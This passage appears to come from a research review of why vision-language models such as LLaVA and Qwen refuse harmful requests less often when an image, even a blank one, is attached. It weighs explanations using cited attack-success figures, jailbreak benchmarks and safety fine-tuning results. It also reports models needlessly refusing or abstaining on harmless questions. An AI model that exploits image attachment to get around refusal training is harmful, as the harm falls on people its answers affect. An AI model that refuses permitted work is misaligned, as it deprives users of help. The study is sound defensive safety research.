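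An image makes some newer models more cautious. On either account, a blank canvas should move these models' hidden states towards refusal or towards the side associated with harm. Zou and colleagues found a comparable shift with a written instruction to check inputs for danger. In most layers, the instruction moved both harmful and harmless inputs towards the unsafe side, which would explain why such instructions also increase needless refusals. Qwen3-VL-8B would be a good model for measuring this shift with a blank canvas, since its weights are public. Wei and colleagues applied JRS-Rem to it, but with harmful pictures, so their results don't show how a blank canvas affects its caution.

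*When Safety Overrides Vision* (Gupta and Chakraborty, August 2026) provides indirect evidence. Gupta and Chakraborty asked Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Phi-3-Vision harmless questions about pictures, with and without an instruction to abstain if the answer was uncertain or not clearly visible. Qwen abstained on 32 per cent of questions from VQA-v2, a general visual test, with the instruction and on none without it.

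The researchers then corrupted each picture and measured how much the score of the first word in the original answer changed. The picture still influenced that word when the model abstained. They take this to mean that the model kept the visual information but didn't express it. The measure shows that the abstention depended on the picture, but it doesn't show that the model had worked out the correct answer.

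Their intervention gives better evidence. They computed the direction from answering to abstaining and subtracted it from the hidden states, then added it in a separate run. The picture and instruction stayed the same. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the results were:

| Test | Condition | Correct | Abstained | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-v2 | Instruction only | 63% | 32% | 5% |
| VQA-v2 | Direction subtracted | 81% | 9% | 10% |
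| VQA-v2 | Direction added | 51% | 45% | 4% |
| POPE | Instruction only | 41% | 56% | 3% |
| POPE | Direction subtracted | 68% | 1% | 33% |
| POPE | Direction added | 34% | 65% | 1% |

(The percentages come from rounded figures and don't all add up to 100.)

On VQA-v2, subtracting the direction raised correct answers by 18 points and incorrect ones by only 5, so Qwen evidently had useful information about many pictures on which it had abstained. On POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, correct answers rose by 27 points and incorrect ones by 30. Guessing would produce about the same split, so the intervention there seems mainly to have made the model guess instead of abstain.

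A model's response can therefore fail to reflect the information it represents internally, as Wei and colleagues propose for harmful requests, but here the model does not give an answer it could give. The comparison is limited because the questions were harmless and the instruction was about uncertainty.

In Phi-3-Vision, the hidden states for answered and abstained questions largely overlapped, but subtracting the direction still reduced abstentions on VQA-v2 from 44 to 33 per cent. A direction can therefore influence behaviour even when the two groups aren't clearly separated.

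## Do these controls separate unfamiliar inputs from safety lost in training?

Control images alone can't separate the effect of unfamiliar inputs from safety lost in training. They can show that a model still refuses harmful text after training on images, but not why it stops refusing when an image is attached. To find the reason, researchers also need results from the original language model and from models whose training differed in known ways.

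### The three conditions needed

Testers need to send the same requests to the language backbone as text, to the vision-language model as text, and to the vision-language model with a control image. If B, V and C are the rates of harmful answers in these conditions, then

C − B = (V − B) + (C − V).

V − B measures how the weight changes affected text requests, so a positive value means safety forgetting on text. C − V is the attachment effect. A fourth condition would pair the original weights with an image to show whether refusal would have survived without the weight changes. It can't be run directly because the backbone can't process images.

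In their 2024 study, Li and colleagues ran all three conditions on the same 750 requests:

| Model | Training of the language model | Backbone, text | Vision-language model, text | Blank image | V − B | C − V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | All weights | 28.93% | 26.13% | 54.13% | −2.80 | +28.00 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, LoRA version | Small added weights | 28.93% | 26.67% | 51.73% | −2.26 | +25.06 |
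| MiniGPT-v2 | Small added weights | 0.13% | 8.67% | 34.00% | +8.54 | +25.33 |
| MiniGPT-4 | None | 0.13% | 2.80% | 8.80% | +2.67 | +6.00 |

LLaVA's small advantage over Vicuna on text could be chance. On these requests, its whole increase in harmful answers came with the image.

V − B can include effects other than changes to the language model's weights. MiniGPT-4's developers left the language model unchanged, yet MiniGPT-4 gave 21 harmful answers to text requests, while its backbone gave only 1. The prompt template or some other part of the set-up must have caused the difference. Part of MiniGPT-v2's 8.54-point increase could have the same cause.

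### Studies that leave out one condition

Liu and colleagues ran their text-only condition on LLaVA, although they call it a test of the backbone, and they report no results for the original Vicuna. Their figures therefore give C − V but not V − B.

Their results still limit how much worse LLaVA can have become at refusing text requests. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 1.91 per cent of VLSafe's requests as text. The rate for Vicuna, its base language model, can't have been below zero, so training on images can have added at most 1.91 percentage points. On the jailbreak prompts, the text-only rate was 12.73 per cent, so training can have added up to 12.73 points.

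Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, left out the other step. They compared three language models, given only text, with the vision-language models built from them, which always received either a blank image or a relevant photograph. The blank image was meant to "simulate pure text generation", but it can itself change whether a model refuses, so the comparison gives only the total, C − B.

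The researchers labelled all 1,800 answers themselves. Every vision-language model gave more harmful answers than its backbone. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, the increase was 27.5 per cent with jailbreak prompts and 6 per cent without them (apparently percentage points). The researchers suggest that training on images made the models forget their safety training, but the attachment effect could have produced the same results without any forgetting.

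### How much text refusal image training removes

In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) measured V − B by sending the same text, without an image, to each vision-language model and its backbone. They used harmful requests from AdvBench and two kinds of questions from XSTest: unsafe ones, and safe ones that sound alarming, such as how to "shoot a photo". They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a standard refusal phrase.

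The table shows each rate for the backbone, then for the vision-language model. The last two columns, calculated from the XSTest rates, give the signal detection measures d′ (how well the model separates unsafe from safe questions) and c (a higher value means the model refuses less readily).

| Models | AdvBench requests not refused | Unsafe questions refused | Safe questions refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
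| Vicuna-7B → LLaVA-1.5-7B | 3.28% → 6.45% | 90.5% → 73.5% | 26.0% → 8.8% | 1.95 → 1.98 | −0.33 → 0.36 |
| Vicuna-13B → LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.38% → 2.12% | 94.5% → 90.0% | 24.8% → 14.8% | 2.28 → 2.33 | −0.46 → −0.12 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat → MiniGPT-v2 | 0.00% → 19.04% | 97.0% → 83.5% | 31.6% → 11.2% | 2.36 → 2.19 | −0.70 → 0.12 |

All three models refused less after training on images, but their ability to tell unsafe questions from safe ones hardly changed. LLaVA-1.5-7B's refusal rate fell by 17 points on unsafe questions and 17.2 points on safe ones. This loss of refusals counts as safety forgetting, but the models seem to have become more willing to answer rather than worse at recognising harm.

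The 17-point loss on unsafe questions seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' 2024 finding that LLaVA was no worse than Vicuna on text. However, the two studies used different requests and scored the answers differently. Zong and colleagues counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a failure, including safe advice, whereas Li and colleagues counted only harmful content. LLaVA may have given harmless answers to some requests that Vicuna refused.

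Harmful examples in the training data explain only part of the loss of safety. Zong and colleagues removed the 247 examples in LLaVA's data that a safety classifier had marked as unsafe, then retrained the model. The 7-billion-parameter version then refused 77.5 per cent of the unsafe questions, recovering only 4 of the 17 percentage points lost.

In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) turned Llama-2-7B-Chat into a vision-language model after removing every training example that a text or image classifier marked as unsafe. The model's attack success rate on text still rose from 10.4 to 54.4 per cent. Most of the test requests came from WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, on which the rate rose from 10.9 to 58.1 per cent. On SORRY-Bench's plainer requests, it rose from 6.5 to 26.2 per cent.

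Safety forgetting therefore does occur on text, but the loss ranges from nothing measurable to 44 points. One likely reason for this range is that Llama-2-Chat initially refused much more than Vicuna, so it had more safety to lose.

### Why surviving text refusal does not prove a distribution shift

LLaVA-1.5-7B refused nearly every VLSafe request when they were given as text alone, but gave unsafe answers to more than half when they came with a blank image. The weights were the same in both conditions, so training on images can't have completely erased the model's ability to refuse these requests.

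This argument rules out complete forgetting, but it leaves three explanations for the failure with an image:

- **Distribution shift.** The backbone learned to refuse text, and that behaviour doesn't carry over to inputs with images. LLaVA has seen many photographs, so images needn't be unfamiliar to the model as a whole. They only need to be missing from the examples that taught it to refuse.
- **Image-specific forgetting.** Training on images changed the weights in a way that weakens refusal when an image is present but mostly spares it for text.
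- **A learned association.** Nearly every training example with an image had a helpful answer, so the model learned that an image calls for one. This habit competes with refusal, which is otherwise intact.

Image-specific forgetting is plausible because damage from training can be worse on image inputs. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained models on image data that included harmful examples. A judge's misalignment score was 70.71 on tests with images and 41.19 on text-only tests. The two tests used different datasets, so differences between the questions may explain some of the gap.

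A result in the 2026 study by Li and colleagues may also be a sign of a learned association. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 90.7 per cent of harmful queries given as text and 76.9 per cent given with a harmful picture. In about half of the cases that changed from refusal to compliance, the model mentioned the picture before complying, as if it were answering an ordinary question about an image. But these pictures were relevant to the requests, so mentioning them may have been natural.

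The explanations make different predictions about training:

| Test | Distribution shift | Image-specific forgetting | Learned association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the language model unchanged and train only the connector | The attachment effect remains | The effect disappears | The effect shrinks, unless the connector learns the habit |
| Train on refusals of harmful requests with images | Refusal returns | Refusal returns | Refusal returns |
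| Train on refusals of harmless questions about images | Refusal of harmful requests may return, since refusal training now includes images | Little improvement, since the model learns nothing new about harm | Refusal of harmful requests returns |
| Look for models that refuse more with a blank image | Possible | Not expected | Possible if training linked images with refusal |

Hidden-state corrections don't help to choose between them, because removing a shift can restore refusal whatever caused the shift.

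### Leaving the language model unchanged

MiniGPT-4 comes closest to the missing fourth condition. Its language model kept its original weights, but attaching a blank image still raised attack success by 6 points, so an attachment effect can occur without forgetting in the language model. MiniGPT-v2 has the same backbone, but its training also adjusted the language model, and the effect was 25 points. This suggests that changing the language model makes the effect much larger, although the models differ in other ways, including their training data.

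Even MiniGPT-4's 6 points aren't clear evidence of distribution shift. Its developers trained the connector to produce vectors that lead the language model to describe pictures, so the connector may have learned to produce vectors that act like an instruction to give a helpful answer.

Lee and colleagues kept layers 6 to 14 of the language model fixed during image training because earlier research had identified them as especially important for refusal. The model lost less safety, but the improvement was mainly on text and was modest on image tests. Changes in these layers therefore seem to explain some of the safety lost on text but much less of the failure with images. Keeping layers 15 to 31 fixed instead did not prevent the decline, although those layers had changed the most.

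The number of weights that training adjusts doesn't predict the loss of safety well. Li and colleagues (2024) concluded that adjusting more weights leaves less safety. But Zong and colleagues found that the LoRA version of LLaVA-1.5-7B, which adjusts far fewer weights, refused fewer unsafe text questions than the fully trained version (69.0 against 73.5 per cent). The gap disappeared when they removed the unsafe examples from the training data, which suggests that the LoRA version had learned more from those examples.

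### Safety training with images

Zong and colleagues also built VLGuard, a dataset for teaching vision-language models to refuse. Its training set has 977 harmful images and 1,023 harmless ones. Each harmless image comes with a safe and an unsafe instruction, which gives about 3,000 examples in total. Developers can mix these into the ordinary image training or train on them afterwards.

Liu and colleagues tested models trained in both ways with a blank image:

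| Requests | Model | Unsafe rate, blank image | VLGuard mixed in | VLGuard afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLSafe | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 56.87% | 0.00% | 0.11% |
| VLSafe | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 38.51% | 0.00% | 0.56% |
| JailbreakLLMs | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 23.94% | 0.76% | 2.65% |
| JailbreakLLMs | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 16.29% | 0.00% | 0.38% |

Training on VLGuard almost eliminated unsafe answers when the image was blank, although VLGuard's images were photographs, memes and advertisements. The weakness is easy to train away, but all three explanations predict this result. The training could have extended refusal to a new kind of input, restored refusal that the model had lost, or replaced one association with another.

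The low unsafe rates may also overstate how much the model learned about harm. In *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025) found that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 92.0 per cent of XSTest's safe text questions before VLGuard training and 77.2 per cent afterwards. The training had made the model more likely to refuse in general, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether the model also refused harmless requests with a blank image.

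Wang and colleagues then changed VLGuard one part at a time. One version replaced its harmful images with random harmless ones, and another replaced its detailed explanations of why a request was harmful with a single sentence of refusal. Attacks in MM-SafetyBench succeeded against LLaVA-1.5-7B 96.37 per cent of the time before training, and less than 0.2 per cent of the time after training on either version. The model didn't need harmful images or detailed explanations to learn to refuse these attacks. Random images worked less well for one of the four models, which was built on Llama-3. It failed to refuse 38.4 per cent of the requests in FigStep, a test that prints harmful requests inside pictures.

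### Refusals of harmless questions

The best evidence for a learned association comes from an experiment with no harmful examples at all. Wang and colleagues took 2,000 conversations from LLaVA-Med, a set of questions about medical images, and replaced one answer in each with "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with your request". They mixed these with 5,000 ordinary examples and trained several models on the result. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the results were:

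| Test | Before | Harmless refusals | VLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench, attack success | 96.37% | 5.60% | 0.18% |
| FigStep, attack success | 100.00% | 0.20% | 0.00% |
| Unsafe text questions refused | 75.5% | 82.0% | 96.5% |
| Safe text questions answered | 92.0% | 90.4% | 77.2% |

Three other models gave similar results, with attack success on MM-SafetyBench falling from at least 93 per cent to below 4 per cent.

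Only 28.57 per cent of the training examples were refusals, yet the trained model refused nearly every harmful request and still answered 99.9 per cent of questions from LLaVA's training set. If it had learned to refuse at random at the training rate, attack success should have stayed around 70 per cent. The researchers conclude that the model could already detect harm in requests with images, but image training had given it a "compliance bias".

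This is hard to reconcile with image-specific forgetting, since the new examples contained nothing about harm. But all the refusals came from one dataset and all the helpful answers from another, so the model may have learned to refuse pictures that looked unlike LLaVA's usual training data. FigStep's pictures of printed lists look unusual in this way. The model also refused 11.6 per cent of harmless requests from another dataset, MMInstruct, up from none before.

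This alternative is at most a partial explanation, because the model's scores on two other tests of questions about pictures barely fell. A better check would use harmless requests printed in the same style as FigStep's. Wang and colleagues didn't test blank images, so their result applies to the attachment effect only if the two weaknesses have the same cause.

Another test added refusals to LLaVA's original image training instead of using them afterwards. With refusals making up 2 per cent of the data, about 13,000 examples, attack success on MM-SafetyBench fell only to 58.93 per cent. If the model only needed to see refusals alongside images, 13,000 should have worked at least as well as 2,000. The weaker result suggests that the balance between refusals and helpful answers matters, which supports the explanation that the model learned an association. However, raising the share to 5 per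 cent brought no further improvement, and the refusals also came at a different stage of training.

### Refusal that does not carry over

Lee and colleagues tested whether safety training with one kind of input improves refusal with the other. They used both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Tulu-2-7B, a related model with less safety training, and first trained each on images:

| Model and safety training | Attack success, text | Attack success, images |
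|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat with images, no further safety training | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| With VLGuard mixed in | 44.8% | 3.1% |
| With VLGuard afterwards | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Tulu-2 with images, no further safety training | 64.7% | 95.4% |
| With text examples of safer answers | 40.9% | 90.8% |
| With image examples of safer answers | 19.5% | 14.0% |

Safety training on text examples reduced Tulu's attack success by almost 24 points on text but by less than 5 on images. This was the last stage of training, so later training can't have erased its effect on images. Refusal can therefore fail to carry over from text to images without any forgetting, as we would expect from a distribution shift. The same result could also occur if the model had already learned to answer questions about images and the text training didn't change that.

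The text and image tests used different requests, so we can't use these figures to measure the effect of attaching an image. Some of the image tests also put the harmful part of the request in the picture, where refusal learned from text may not help.

A model can also refuse harmful requests in one image task but not in another. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, an October 2026 preprint, compares harmful questions about an image with harmful requests to locate something in one. On one benchmark, the original model refused 78.0 per cent of the questions but only 9.7 per cent of the location requests. Both tasks included an image, so the presence of an image alone can't explain the gap. How the model learned to respond to each task seems to matter too.

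### Models that become more cautious

Image-specific forgetting can't explain why some models refuse more with a blank image. In the September 2026 preprint by Zhang and colleagues, a blank canvas raised refusals of borderline requests by 8, 1 and 28 percentage points in three successive generations of Qwen models. Safety training with images could have taught the newest, Qwen3-VL-8B, to refuse more often when an image is present, the opposite of the association proposed for LLaVA.

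Such training can make a related model more cautious. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* cites a 2026 result for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a version that reasons before it answers. VLGuard training raised its refusals on MOSSBench, a set of harmless requests with images, from 21.0 to 95.0 per cent. This result doesn't show that Qwen's developers used similar data, or that the model became more cautious with images than with text alone.

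Qwen2.5-VL, the middle generation, does not fit a simple version of this explanation. *Seeing the Threat* (Ren, Dras and Naseem, 2025) lists it among the newer models that received safety training after their developers had combined images and text, yet a blank canvas barely changed its refusals. Safety training with images may have to take a particular form to create the effect, or some other change between the releases may be responsible.
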